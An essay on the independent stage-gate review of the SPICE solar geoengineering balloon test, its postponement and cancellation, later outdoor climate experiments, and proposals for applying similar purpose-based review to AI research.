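# The SPICE geoengineering stage-gate as a template for reviewing risky AI research

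## The SPICE balloon test and the panel that reviewed it

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management, means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the stratosphere. Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was a British research project on the subject, publicly funded from 2010. It planned a small outdoor test of equipment, called the testbed, in which a balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose that sprayed water. In June 2011 an independent panel reviewed the testbed against five criteria, three of which went beyond safety and legality. The funders postponed the test that September, and the researchers cancelled it in May 2012. *Good governance for geoengineering* (Macnaghten and Owen, 2011) presented the review as the first attempt to govern a climate-engineering research project. The review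 is also a possible model for other fields, such as artificial intelligence (AI) research, in which a harmless experiment may lead to a harmful technology.

### The project and the testbed

Large volcanic eruptions temporarily cool the planet because their particles reflect sunlight in the stratosphere. Richard Owen recounts in *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris* (2014) that global temperature fell by about half a degree Celsius for several months after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. Owen drafted the panel's criteria, and his chapter is the most detailed account of the review. Engineers might copy the volcanic effect by releasing very fine sulphate particles at an altitude of about 20 km. Cost would probably not stop them, and the side effects are the greater worry. Owen lists changes in rainfall (possibly including the tropical monsoons), effects on polar ozone, and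 warming at five to ten times the gradual rate if the spraying suddenly stopped. These are all dangers of deployment, which means using a technology at the scale its designers intended.

The SPICE team wanted to find out which particles would suit the purpose and how much of them would be needed, how to deliver them to the stratosphere, and how deployment would affect the climate and the environment. Matthew Watson, an Earth scientist at the University of Bristol, led the project, which brought together several British universities and Marshall Aerospace. Three research councils, the public bodies that fund British science, paid for it, led by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC).

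The testbed served the second aim. According to the ETC Group (2011), an environmental organisation that opposed the test, the test was to take place between 6 and 23 October 2011 on a disused military airstrip at Sculthorpe in Norfolk. In a statement in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, Watson said the test involved 150 litres of pure water, or two bath loads. Press reports at the time gave the same figure, and Owen's "bath tub full of water" seems to be a looser description.

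The test was meant to give the engineers data they lacked on how a balloon and hose move in different winds. The water itself was of little scientific interest. Members of the team explained in The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* that they planned to check their computer models against those data and then use the models to design a tethered balloon 20 km high. The work package that contained the testbed accounted for about £500,000 of a £1.6 million grant.

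*Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023), a slide presentation by Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the review panel, describes the test both as a balloon spraying water from a height of one kilometre and as the UK's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. Both descriptions are accurate. The usual checks on research dealt with the first, and Owen reports that the universities' ethics committees approved the testbed "with little or no comment."

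### How the research councils made the gate

A stage gate is a point at which a project must meet set criteria before it receives money or permission for its next stage. The tool comes from new-product management, and Owen cites R. Cooper's 1990 article *Stage-gate systems* as its source. A company splits its investment into phases, and between phases its managers decide whether to continue, stop or change the plan, usually based on technical feasibility, market potential and risk. The research councils used the same structure but replaced most of these criteria.

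The idea of a stage-gate came from a funding workshop. In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had recommended a ten-year programme of geoengineering research. In mid-March 2010 the research councils held a "sandpit", where scientists from different disciplines spend a few intensive days inventing projects while mentors help them and referee the results on the spot. Two projects won funding, SPICE and a desk-based study of how to assess geoengineering proposals. Because the Royal Society's report had already shown how sensitive the subject was, someone at the sandpit proposed that the money for the field trial should depend on an independent stage-gate review.

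The funders had committed to a stage-gate before anyone knew what its criteria would be or who would apply them. In late autumn 2010, representatives of the research councils, the SPICE team and a number of social scientists met to settle both questions. They struggled to agree in what Owen remembers as "a lively discussion". At the end of the meeting, he spoke to the EPSRC's representatives about drawing up criteria from what people had said. He added ideas from responsible innovation, an approach that asks researchers and funders to examine the purposes and wider effects of research while it can still be changed. At the time, Owen and colleagues were developing these ideas into a framework with four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

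*Time for a Government Advisory Committee on Geoengineering Research*, an outside assessment in the American policy journal *Issues in Science and Technology*, credits the gate with opening a space for public dialogue. It also describes the gate as messy and ad hoc, and says the scientists saw it as a moving target. Macnaghten and Owen conceded much of this in 2011, writing that the framework should have existed before the project did and that the money and structures for the social research should have come earlier.

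### The panel, its criteria and its powers

The panel met in mid-June 2011. Its five members were two social scientists, an atmospheric scientist, an engineer with expertise in high-altitude balloons and an adviser to an environmental NGO (non-governmental organisation). Owen and research council staff attended as observers. The table paraphrases the five criteria and shows what the SPICE team had to submit for each and how the panel judged it.

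| Criterion | What the team had to submit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety: the test is safe, and the team has identified its main risks and manages them to an acceptable level | A risk register | Pass |
| 2. Legality: the test complies with the relevant regulations, such as those on flying tethered balloons | A statement of regulatory compliance | Pass |
| 3. Communication: the team can explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to outsiders, and has taken advice on this | A communication plan that draws on dialogue with stakeholders | Pass pending further work |
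| 4. Future applications: the team has described possible uses and their impacts, and has ways to review them as new information emerges | An account of the envisaged uses and their intended and unintended effects, with a review of the risks, uncertainties and social, political and ethical questions of solar geoengineering | Pass pending further work |
| 5. Public views: the team has identified ways to understand what the public and stakeholders think of those uses and impacts | A description of those ways | Pass pending further work |

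The first two criteria concerned harm that the experiment itself could cause. The panel seems to have had little concern about a small quantity of water over an empty airfield, and Owen writes that the team passed both criteria convincingly. The other three took more argument. The panel wanted a communication strategy based on real engagement with stakeholders and the public. It also wanted the team to think harder about the different ways the testbed might lead to deployment and what each would mean for society, and to have substantive discussions with stakeholders about the technology's intended use as well as the project.

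As worded, the fourth criterion required the team to describe future uses and arrange to keep them under review, but not to show that the uses were acceptable. The fifth required the team to have ways of finding out what people thought, and public hostility would not in itself have meant failure. The panel was therefore judging how well the researchers had prepared for the questions their work raised, and it had no criterion for whether the answers were good enough to justify the test.

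For each criterion, the panel could only recommend a pass, a pass pending further information or a fail. The research councils then took the final decision on the testbed. At the beginning of the meeting, the councils made clear that whether SPICE should have received funding at all was not up for discussion. Owen calls this "a distinct limitation" and believes that the process would have been better and more legitimate if the councils had applied the same tests at the 2009 planning workshop and the 2010 sandpit, where they made the decisions to fund.

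Most of what is public about the meeting comes from people with a stake in it. Owen wrote the criteria, Macnaghten chaired the panel, and both were developing the framework the review used. Watson, whose team was under review, gave a matching account on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011). He wrote that the team had passed, pending work on stakeholder engagement, communication and the broader context of the research. Three days earlier, he had written that the testbed was sound on environmental, safety, ethical and legal grounds. Yet he found the panel's "very rigorous examination" fair and even-handed, and wondered whether the team should have asked for help sooner.

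### Postponement

The June verdict was a conditional pass, which could be read in two ways. Watson understood it to mean that preparations for the balloon could continue while the team widened its engagement, so the project kept working towards an October launch and held a press briefing. Macnaghten and Owen later wrote that nobody should have announced a date before the team had met the criteria. In his blog, Watson (2011) agreed with most of their lessons but defended the announcement. He wrote that the team had wanted to be open about the test and had needed clearer signals that the funders were likely to enforce the gate.

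On 26 September 2011 the research councils met Owen, Macnaghten and members of the SPICE team, and decided to postpone the testbed until the team had finished the outstanding work. They intended to reconvene the panel later that year. EPSRC announced the delay three days later and attributed it to the panel's advice. Watson wrote that the SPICE scientists and engineers supported the delay. It was meant to be short, but Hugh Hunt, a University of Cambridge engineer on the team, pointed out in Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* that winter weather would make it hard to fly the balloon before spring.

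On the day of the decision, the research councils also received a letter from more than 50 NGOs. The *SPICE Opposition Letter* (2011), addressed to Chris Huhne, the Secretary of State for Energy and Climate Change, asked the government to suspend the whole project and cancel the test. It argued that the experiment's "sole purpose is to engineer the hardware" for later injections of chemicals, and that such research distracted from the immediate need to cut emissions. It said little about direct risk. In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity had made a non-binding agreement to hold back geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except for small studies in a controlled setting. The letter argued that a hose reaching a kilometre into the sky was hardly a controlled setting, and that many governments in the global South would conclude that Britain was not negotiating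 in good faith on emissions.

Scientific American reported that the postponement came after 60 organisations had petitioned the minister, but Watson denied that their letter caused it and said that the decision came before the letter arrived. The June verdict supports him, since the panel had asked for more engagement three months earlier. In August Watson was already drafting a brief on "sticky questions" for EPSRC, in preparation for media interest, so expected opposition may still have influenced the funders. Geoengineering Politics (2011), a blog that followed the dispute, reported that Huhne's department rejected all the campaigners' arguments and repeated that research councils, not ministers, should decide on funding for particular projects.

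### The patent and the cancellation

During the autumn the team began work on the outstanding criteria. The research councils had already commissioned public workshops for the stage gate, and EPSRC paid for further work with stakeholders. *Public engagement on geoengineering research* (Parkhill and Pidgeon, 2011) reports on these workshops. Owen writes that, during discussions after the review, Watson learned of a patent application for a device to deliver particles to the stratosphere by balloon and hose.

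Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names the applicants as Peter Davidson, a consultant, and two Cambridge engineers, Hunt and Chris Burgoyne. Davidson had filed the application shortly before the 2010 sandpit, where he was one of the mentors. It is less clear how much the funders knew. Davidson told Cressey, for *Nature*'s *Canceled*, that EPSRC had been "well aware I might have some IP" before it approved the project, and that he had stayed out of the sandpit's discussions of SPICE. The team also wrote in The Conversation that the potential conflict of interest was disclosed to the funders before the award. But another mentor, Tim Kruger, knew only that Davidson was looking into commercial opportunities, and Watson said that the project team learned the details a year into the project, and that they caused many members "significant discomfort." EPSRC later reviewed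 the matter and found no evidence that anyone had broken its rules on conflicts of interest.

The patent application damaged SPICE because the partners had agreed among themselves to publish all their results and not to profit from them. They also supported the Oxford Principles, a set of five research rules that call for regulating geoengineering as a public good and fully disclosing research plans. Critics had been questioning the motives behind the test for months, and the application was a private claim on the technology that most of the team had not known about. As Hunt protested, a patent would have been unremarkable in most engineering projects. He said that the applicants expected no revenue, that any income would go to climate charities, and that he would be more afraid of oil companies holding such patents.

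In mid-May 2012 Watson announced that all the partners had decided together to cancel the testbed. He gave three reasons, stressing that the explanation was his own. First, no international agreement governed such experiments, and even a harmless one-in-twenty scale model felt "somewhat premature" to him, though many colleagues disagreed. The second reason was the patent application. Third, the issues needed long discussion, but the test was losing its value as the project neared its end, so further postponement would amount to cancellation.

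Hunt said more bluntly that EPSRC had forbidden the team to spend the money until it gave approval, that this had "taken a very long time", and that the team had had enough of waiting. EPSRC's statement of 22 May cited the patent application and the team's concerns about governance, and said that the research councils accepted the decision. These accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. The rest of SPICE continued, and the engineers turned to kites and laboratory measurements to check their models, but they regarded the loss of data from the testbed as a serious setback. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's study, called the balloon test "an optional extra" to more important science.

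### What the gate caused

The stage-gate's clearest effect was to delay the test. By the summer of 2011 the testbed had funding, the universities' approval and a date, and the panel had found the test safe and lawful. The government was unwilling to intervene. Without the gate, the balloon would very probably have flown that October, weather permitting. The test had passed the conventional checks on research, and those checks had missed nothing they were designed to catch.

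The gate helped expose the patent, but how much it helped is harder to measure. Owen ties the discovery to the questioning that followed the review, and questions about purpose and future use were a likely way to uncover a commercial interest. But none of the five criteria mentioned patents or conflicts of interest, and some of the people involved had known about the patent since 2010, so Watson might have learned of it some other way. He did learn of it while the test was still on hold and the team could act on the news.

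The panel did not fail the team on any criterion, and neither it nor the research councils ever ruled against the test. Peter Cox, the climate scientist who had directed the sandpit, observed that the team never cleared the gate, which is different from being turned down. But the delay had much the same effect as a refusal. The grant was for a fixed period, the team had to do work that nobody had planned or budgeted for, and every month of waiting made the experiment less useful. The researchers withdrew before anyone had to decide whether a safe and legal test should go ahead despite what it might lead to.

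## Responsible innovation: judging the purpose of research as well as its risks

The idea that researchers should answer for where their work may lead is older than SPICE. In 1980 David Collingridge, a theorist of technology policy, described a dilemma of control. While a technology is new, society can still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify interfering. Once the harms are plain, change is slow and expensive. Jack Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, points out that Collingridge still wanted ways to govern technology despite the dilemma, mainly by keeping it open to correction. Responsible innovation has the same aim. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten set out their version in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They designed it for the research councils and developed it partly through SPICE, but argued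 that it could be used more widely. Miles Brundage later applied it to AI.

### The four dimensions

Anticipation means considering several plausible outcomes of the research, including unintended uses and effects, without claiming to predict which will happen. Reflexivity means that researchers and funders examine their own assumptions and motives, and how they have defined the problem. A reflexive engineer on SPICE would have asked why the world needs a way to lift particles into the stratosphere as well as how to build one. Inclusion means involving the public and outside groups with a stake in the research early enough for their views to influence it. Responsiveness means changing the direction of the research in light of the other three.

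Owen matches these dimensions to the five SPICE criteria in a table, listing reflexivity for all five. The criterion on future applications also drew on anticipation, and those on communication and public views also drew on inclusion, which Owen calls inclusive deliberation. The match is loose for safety and legality, because any safety review would require a risk register and a statement of compliance, and calling them reflexive adds little. The new parts of the framework went into the other three criteria.

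None of the criteria is paired with responsiveness, probably because the panel was judging documents and plans, whereas responsiveness depends on what people do afterwards. In SPICE, the stage-gate itself provided responsiveness, because the research councils were withholding the money for the testbed and could insist on changes. If the councils had lacked that power, the team could have anticipated, reflected and consulted, and still flown the balloon as planned.

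### What the usual checks leave out

*Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) describes two established ways of governing research. Risk assessment covers what harm an experiment could do and how the researchers will manage it. Ethics committees protect the rights of participants. SPICE satisfied both, but neither covers why anyone wants the result.

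Members of the public ask about the purpose of research when consulted early about a new technology. Stilgoe and his co-authors cite a large British dialogue on synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for new functions, whose report drew out five questions for scientists. Only one, what else the work might do, resembles a question about risk. The others were about the purpose of the work, why the scientists wanted to do it, what they would gain and how they knew they were right.

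Geoengineering is defined by its intent, so the same release of particles may be ordinary cloud physics in one project and geoengineering in another. Owen observes that the researcher's intention may be the only difference between the two. A reviewer who considers only the physical effects of the work, and not its purpose, will therefore miss what makes it controversial.

Another concern is that research can narrow later choices. The philosopher Dale Jamieson warned in 1996 that in many cases "research leads unreflectively to development." One option attracts money, careers and supporters while alternatives lose ground, a process known as lock-in. There may also be no later stage at which society can decide with full knowledge. According to Stilgoe, the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argue that only full-scale deployment could properly test solar geoengineering, because natural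 climate variability would mask the effect of anything smaller. Other researchers reply that careful scaling up would make smaller tests informative.

The claim about momentum is the weakest part of this case. It is a forecast about how institutions behave, and SPICE cannot confirm it because the balloon never flew. But a funder can ask about deployment without thinking it likely, as long as the path to deployment is plausible and the question will be harder to act on later.

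### What people outside the project thought

Stilgoe and colleagues interviewed 29 people who had followed the dispute about what troubled them: 12 representatives of environmental and humanitarian organisations, 11 scientists and six others. They also held a workshop where 15 people, seven of them from NGOs, discussed their concerns. The researchers found a surprising degree of agreement that the testbed posed no direct environmental risk but was still contentious and deserved more discussion. One person conceded that the trial was not risky but added that "it was being done for a reason, and the reason is risky." Another said the patent application had tied the balloon explicitly to geoengineering.

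The agreement about safety is the more informative result. The researchers sought people with critical but constructive views and asked them to recommend others, so they were bound to hear that the test was contentious. That selection does not explain why critics agreed that the test was safe. The authors also had a stake in the matter, because Watson led SPICE, Kirsty Kuo worked on it, and Stilgoe had helped to write the framework. They say that the sample does not represent wider opinion.

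For the stage gate, the research councils commissioned workshops with people who had no prior involvement. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes the workshops, which brought together 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham for a day and a half in each city. A recruitment agency approached people in public places and told them only that they would discuss society's responses to climate change. On the first day, participants learned about four kinds of geoengineering, including stratospheric particles, but not about SPICE. For homework, they explained what they had learned to a friend or relative. On the second day, they heard about the testbed and the stage gate, wrote their own questions and put them to an engineer from the project.

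Almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were fully comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. They accepted the test on condition that it was safe and that the team was open about it, above all with people living nearby. They also wanted funding decisions to rest as much on ethics and governance as on science and engineering, and work on international rules to be under way already. Some doubted the order of the research. One said that scientists had to "see whether the technique works before you can deliver it." Others asked how much a one-kilometre hose could reveal about a 20-kilometre one.

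Owen places these workshops after the panel's meeting, but Pidgeon and colleagues say the panel had their report in June 2011 and judged that it met the part of the fifth criterion that concerned the public. Their account is more reliable because they ran the study. So the panel asked for more work even though it knew that members of the public would, on the whole, have allowed the test. It still wanted engagement with organised groups, which the workshops had deliberately left out.

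Macnaghten and the sociologist Bronislaw Szerszynski got a more negative response from their own focus groups, reported in *Living the Global Social Experiment* (2013). They asked people what sort of world solar geoengineering might bring about. As Owen summarises the results, participants would accept the technology only if scientists could foresee the side effects and show that the method worked, governments used it only against climate change, and democracies could control it. Participants thought most of this implausible. Even those who conditionally accepted the idea at first became more sceptical as they learned more, and some came to doubt the value of even limited research.

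The findings from the two sets of focus groups conflict less than they seem to, because the groups discussed different things. Pidgeon's participants judged a small engineering test with a fixed end, while Macnaghten and Szerszynski's judged a future with geoengineering. Someone could reasonably accept the balloon test and still dread a stratospheric programme, as most of Pidgeon's participants did. But the contrast also shows how much the organisers' framing can shape participants' answers. Steve Rayner, who co-wrote the Oxford Principles, objected that Macnaghten and Szerszynski had treated the technology's essential character as settled when it was still very uncertain.

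Studies of this size are good at uncovering people's concerns and the reasons behind them, but they cannot show how common a view is. A finding about "almost all" of 32 people cannot be used to estimate British opinion, let alone opinion in the countries that deployment might harm most. A series of group discussions without a comparison group also cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of the material, the facilitator or the other people in the room. The finding that people become more sceptical as they learn more is therefore a hypothesis for larger studies to test. The more modest claim that people who accept an experiment as safe may still object to its purpose has better support, because it requires only that some people hold that view, and both the interviews and the workshops found people who did.

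### Should harmless experiments need special permission?

Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law, and David Keith, a leading geoengineering researcher, proposed a much lighter system in *Science* in 2013. As Owen reports it, scientists would accept government authority over the field, but funders and regulators would coordinate informally, without new laws. A moratorium would cover experiments large enough to produce a detectable change in the climate. Research below a second, much lower limit could proceed under existing rules, perhaps with modest extra requirements and more transparency. Parson and Keith suggested calculating the limits by multiplying the change an experiment makes to the Earth's energy balance by the area affected and the duration. The SPICE testbed, which would have sprayed only water, would have fallen far below the lower limit.

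Their case rests on incentives as well as risk. Low-risk research may have scientific value, and heavily regulating anything called geoengineering would give scientists a reason to call their work something else. Regulators would then know less about the field.

Stilgoe and colleagues replied that such limits were an attempt to separate research from a political argument it is already part of. People will disagree about where to draw the line, and an experiment below it can still cause a public dispute, as SPICE did. Limits that scientists define "will not in themselves command public credibility." A SPICE scientist whom Stilgoe interviewed objected to the wish for a "bright line" because it undermined the project's assignment to look far ahead and consider dangers such as lock-in.

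This reply is strong on legitimacy but weaker on relabelling. Its authors cite E-PEACE, an American cloud-formation experiment that was clearly relevant to geoengineering. The E-PEACE investigators did not present it as geoengineering research, and it attracted much less attention than SPICE. The reply accepts that scientists can reclassify their work to escape burdensome rules, but says that this should not stop attempts at better governance. *Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022), a survey of outdoor climate experiments, finds it unclear whether the E-PEACE team had geoengineering in mind at all. Such uncertainty makes any review of purpose difficult, because an inspector can calculate an experiment's physical effect without the researchers' help but depends heavily on them to learn its aim.

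Keith's comments on SPICE complicate his position. He had said before the dispute that some experiments with "trivial environmental impact" nevertheless "have non-trivial implications", and that a few years of debate would be healthier than rushing ahead. Stilgoe also quotes a BBC interview in which Keith called SPICE "a very misguided way to start experimentation." Keith thought the test would only make delivery a little cheaper, and that cost was the one problem solar geoengineering did not have. This is a judgement about purpose, and a harsher one than the panel's. Keith could consistently hold that an experiment is pointless and that no special body should have the power to stop it, since ordinary peer review exists to weed out pointless experiments, but SPICE had passed peer review and been funded.

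### Experts or the public

Harald Stelzer, a philosopher at the University of Graz, accepts in *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering. A Step Back to Technology Assessment* (2020) that someone should examine the social and ethical side of geoengineering, but doubts that the public should do it. He argues that stakeholders often disagree about what the problem is, and that more discussion will not settle conflicts of interest or of basic values. Powerful participants can steer the process. New participatory bodies may displace democratic institutions without having earned the same legitimacy. A majority may also be wrong, so its approval does not make a technology acceptable.

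Stelzer proposes returning to technology assessment, the older practice in which experts from several disciplines advise policymakers on a technology's likely consequences, and giving ethics a larger role in it. The experts would identify the groups affected and assign them interests, rights and obligations without asking them. They would then judge each technology by criteria such as whether its operators could stop it and reverse its effects, how much foreign material it releases and whether a small trial is possible. They would aim to reach a recommendation, whereas responsible innovation tends to widen the debate. Stelzer concedes that this is less democratic, that the data on people's interests would be less reliable and that nobody outside would check the experts' preferences.

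The SPICE case supports his argument less than he claims. He writes that "the increased participatory activities led to an open petition" from more than 50 organisations against the project. But by Owen's dates, the petition arrived on the day the research councils postponed the test, before the team had carried out the extra engagement. The only organised public engagement on the testbed before then seems to have been the workshops with 32 members of the public, most of whom would have let the test proceed. The announcement of an October launch is a more likely trigger for the petition.

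SPICE was also closer to Stelzer's model than he suggests. Five specialists judged the testbed, and the public supplied evidence but had no vote. His general objections still apply, because a panel has to decide whose views to seek and how much weight to give them, and the SPICE criteria did not specify either.

### Does such review simply stop research?

A sceptic could object that reviewing the purpose of research amounts to banning it, since a determined opponent can always imagine a bad future. The SPICE trial was cancelled, so it is not enough to settle the objection, but later and parallel trials help to test it.

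The closest comparison is the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), which Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch planned at Harvard University. A steerable balloon would release small plumes of calcium carbonate, about 100 grams, some 20 km up, then turn back and measure how the particles spread. Keith and colleagues estimated that this would affect the climate less than a single airliner flight. The team regarded the risks as technical and environmental, and considered them negligible. Low and colleagues report that the experiment nonetheless led to the creation of an independent advisory committee, which began legal, engineering, financial and societal reviews. The committee recommended wide public engagement on the experiment's implications, but the team objected that this was too restrictive. The two sides settled on consulting people in the flight area about local concerns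 and how to govern research.

None of that consultation had taken place when opposition broke out in February 2021. The team was planning a first flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden that would test the equipment and release nothing. Environmental groups wrote to Swedish ministries. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, told the committee that nobody could judge the flight apart from the project's larger aims, and complained that nobody had sought the Saami's agreement. The team suspended the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Defining the scope of review more narrowly had not protected SCoPEx from the objection SPICE had faced. But SCoPEx also had an outside committee, so it does not show what would have happened without one.

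In a broader survey, Low and colleagues screened 44 projects from 1990 onwards and studied 21 closely. Ten were on enhanced weathering, in which crushed rock absorbs carbon dioxide, four on fertilising the ocean to grow plankton, three on brightening marine clouds, three on stratospheric particles and one on protecting ice. Many went ahead. A Russian team released sulphate particles at low altitude in 2008 with no visible protest. Australian researchers completed the first phase of a cloud-brightening trial over the Great Barrier Reef in 2020, after complying with national environmental law and obtaining the consent of the area's indigenous custodian. They presented the trial as a way to protect coral and did not mention geoengineering.

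Lohafex, a German and Indian ocean-fertilisation experiment of 2009, is the best evidence that a review under political pressure can end in approval. Campaigners accused Germany of breaching international guidelines, and its ministries halted the work while they sought independent rulings on its environmental impact and legality. The rulings favoured the experiment, and within weeks the scientists had resumed and collected their data. But the reviewers were considering the kinds of question on which SPICE had also passed easily. SPICE and SCoPEx, the two stratospheric projects whose outside panels raised wider social questions, both ended without a flight.

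These cases suggest that a project's fate depends more on its technology, its label and the attention of campaigners than on whether it was reviewed. Low and colleagues find that conditions are least permissive for work on stratospheric particles, while enhanced weathering has met very little high-profile opposition. They chose most of their 21 cases because they were controversial or influential, so the sample can't be used to estimate a success rate. But protest also stopped projects that had no gate, which is evidence against the claim that review is what stops experiments. The survey includes no example of a contested experiment that passed a review of its purpose and then went ahead.

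In 2025, fourteen years after the research councils postponed the SPICE balloon, a British public funder was again prepared to pay for outdoor solar geoengineering research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, announced about £57 million for 21 projects in its Exploring Climate Cooling programme, including plans for a handful of small outdoor experiments. ARIA required the teams to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before any of these experiments could begin. It also set up an independent committee to oversee the programme.

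## Proposals and existing reviews for AI research

Most attempts to bring responsible innovation to AI apply its four dimensions (anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness) to the field as a whole. Proposals to put a gate like SPICE's before a particular AI experiment are much rarer, but several AI reviews already in use share parts of the gate's design.

### Brundage's verdict on AI governance

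Brundage (2019), in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation, judged AI governance on each dimension and found it weak on all four.

On anticipation, Brundage found many forecasts but no common method, and forecasters rarely built on one another's work. He contrasted this with energy policy, where a US government agency tracks prices and volumes and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gathers and compares expert views. AI had no such body, and the field had missed important developments. For example, a 2005 collection of essays on the next 25 years of AI mentioned only in passing neural networks, which later came to dominate the field.

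Brundage took his evidence on reflexivity from a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. AI researchers disagreed widely about how soon machines would reach certain abilities, but tended to believe that their colleagues agreed with them. Brundage suggested that researchers seldom discussed their assumptions openly.

On inclusion, Brundage compared two American exercises in which he had taken part. NASA brought together a representative sample of the public to discuss asteroids and inform a real decision, with prepared materials and trained facilitators. The White House's 2016 AI workshops, which were partly meant to engage the public, consisted largely of lectures and questions. Within the AI field, "inclusion" had mostly come to mean the gender and racial diversity of researchers. He supported such diversity but thought people affected by AI should also have a direct say in its design.

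Responsiveness was no better, because some ethical principles were too abstract to guide daily work and more specific ones went unenforced. Under robotics principles that EPSRC sponsored in 2011, designers should not make robots that deceive vulnerable users, but Brundage knew of no country that had made this law. He also observed that people in AI, as in other fields, present a technology as new when they want funding and as ordinary when someone proposes to govern it.

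Brundage based these judgments on his reading of the literature and his own experience, and they describe the field before 2020. Leading developers have since published safety policies and given outside assessors access. His criticism of inclusion is the least outdated, because none of the newer arrangements described below gives the public a formal role.

### Why publication matters so much in AI

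Brundage also argued that the framework needed adapting because AI is a general-purpose technology. Economists use this term for the few inventions, such as electricity, that keep improving, are used across the economy and lead to further inventions. The SPICE hose had one obvious use at full scale, whereas a language model can write poetry, computer programs or disinformation, and its developers cannot list everything people will do with it. Copies are also cheap and spread quickly. Brundage concluded that decisions about publishing AI systems were central to responsible innovation in the field.

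His main example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI feared misuse, so it released progressively larger versions over several months while it gathered information about the risks and benefits. Brundage, who took part in this work, calls the method staged release. When the largest version came out that November, a public website was offering it within an hour. Other organisations were building similar models, so one developer's caution could have only a limited effect. OpenAI therefore discussed the risks with them and argued that developers should warn one another before publishing.

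Staged release resembles a stage gate because each step can depend on what the last one revealed. But OpenAI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. It had also already built the model, so staged release controlled who could use it, whereas the SPICE gate stopped researchers from carrying out a test.

The dissertation addressed more than publication. In 2015 Brundage had proposed that AI researchers ask how different kinds of AI could affect society, which uses deserved priority, and what the public wanted. The SPICE panel could have asked Watson's team much the same questions. In 2019 he added a question about how to prevent harmful uses and how developers could cooperate on publication. He also warned that his foresight methods could entrench the power of a small group if only that group used them.

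### Responsible innovation as risk management

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) drew on meetings and interviews with more than 200 experts for *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a more recent study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They describe responsible innovation in practice as identifying the risks and benefits of the work, estimating their likelihood and scale, and using the results to guide or limit design.

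Boulanin and colleagues found uneven progress. The largest AI companies test their models with sets of expert questions, for example on biological weapons, and with red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to draw out harmful behaviour. Small and medium-sized companies said that harmful uses of their products were rarely a top priority and that they lacked the staff to assess them. Many large universities have review boards, but researchers usually have to approach them, and some publish without doing so. Academics advance their careers by publishing papers and get no credit towards promotion for withholding them.

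The SIPRI study concludes that self-governance will not be enough. Everyone benefits if AI developers are careful, but each company gains by moving first. Companies may also abandon their commitments when markets or politics change. The study therefore recommends that governments coordinate minimum standards, pay for independent testing and support better training for students. Some of its evidence on company practice comes from closed meetings in which companies described their own successes, so it is better evidence of what companies say they do than of how well it works.

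The version of responsible innovation in the SIPRI study is narrower than the one behind SPICE. Its tests cover how people could misuse a model, which is part of the panel's criterion on future applications. They do not cover why a company wants to build the model, or whether the public would want it to. Philip Inglesant (2025), who teaches responsible innovation, thinks this is the more urgent gap. He argues in *Responsible AI* that the main danger is AI that works as intended and has harmful consequences that people could have foreseen. He complains that governments competing for AI investment accept basic safety testing but dismiss these wider questions as hostile to business.

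### Has anyone proposed a SPICE gate for AI?

No published proposal seems to name the SPICE stage gate as a model for reviewing AI research. The closest ones omit either SPICE or the stage gate.

Stilgoe proposed a test for AI in *We Need a Weizenbaum Test for AI* (*Science*, 2023), naming it after Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who became a critic of his own field. IGC Publishing's *Testing AI, Students, 3* (2023) lists the test's six questions. The first four are who will benefit, who will bear the costs, what the technology will mean for future generations, and how it will affect economies, security and people's sense of being human. The other two are whether the technology is reversible and what limits society should place on it. The SPICE panel raised similar kinds of question, but a stage-gate would also need someone to judge the answers and something to withhold if they are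 poor.

In *Geoengineering Tensions*, the philosopher of science Adrian Currie draws a lesson from SPICE for emerging technologies in general. He argues that the cancellation may have made geoengineering look like a bad bet for scientists and funders. The work was already speculative, and it crossed disciplines in ways that academic hiring tends not to reward. Anyone who designs a review should therefore consider how it changes scientists' incentives. Currie limits his argument to universities and leaves industry for later work, although companies build the most advanced AI.

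People who work on geoengineering have also noticed the similarity to AI. In *Readiness Is Not a Destination*, Peterson (2026) writes that both fields face questions about how to decide under uncertainty, keep decisions legitimate and coordinate fragmented institutions. *When Governance Lags*, from the same organisation, draws lessons from AI for solar geoengineering.

*The Moral Check* (2026) proposes stage gates for AI, and strong results at one gate could not make up for failure at another. The first would be a pass-or-fail check before training, in which a developer would have to show that its purpose was legitimate to receive computing power. Two more gates would score the training process and the model's resistance to attack, each with a pass mark of 75 out of 100. The last would require a combined score of at least 80 before deployment, and any critical breach would reduce that score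 to zero.

This proposal is closer to SPICE than most AI proposals, because it calls for a review of purpose while the developer can still abandon the project. But the hardest part is judging whether a purpose is legitimate, and a yes-or-no gate does not settle how to do that. The SPICE panel avoided that judgement by assessing only the researchers' preparation.

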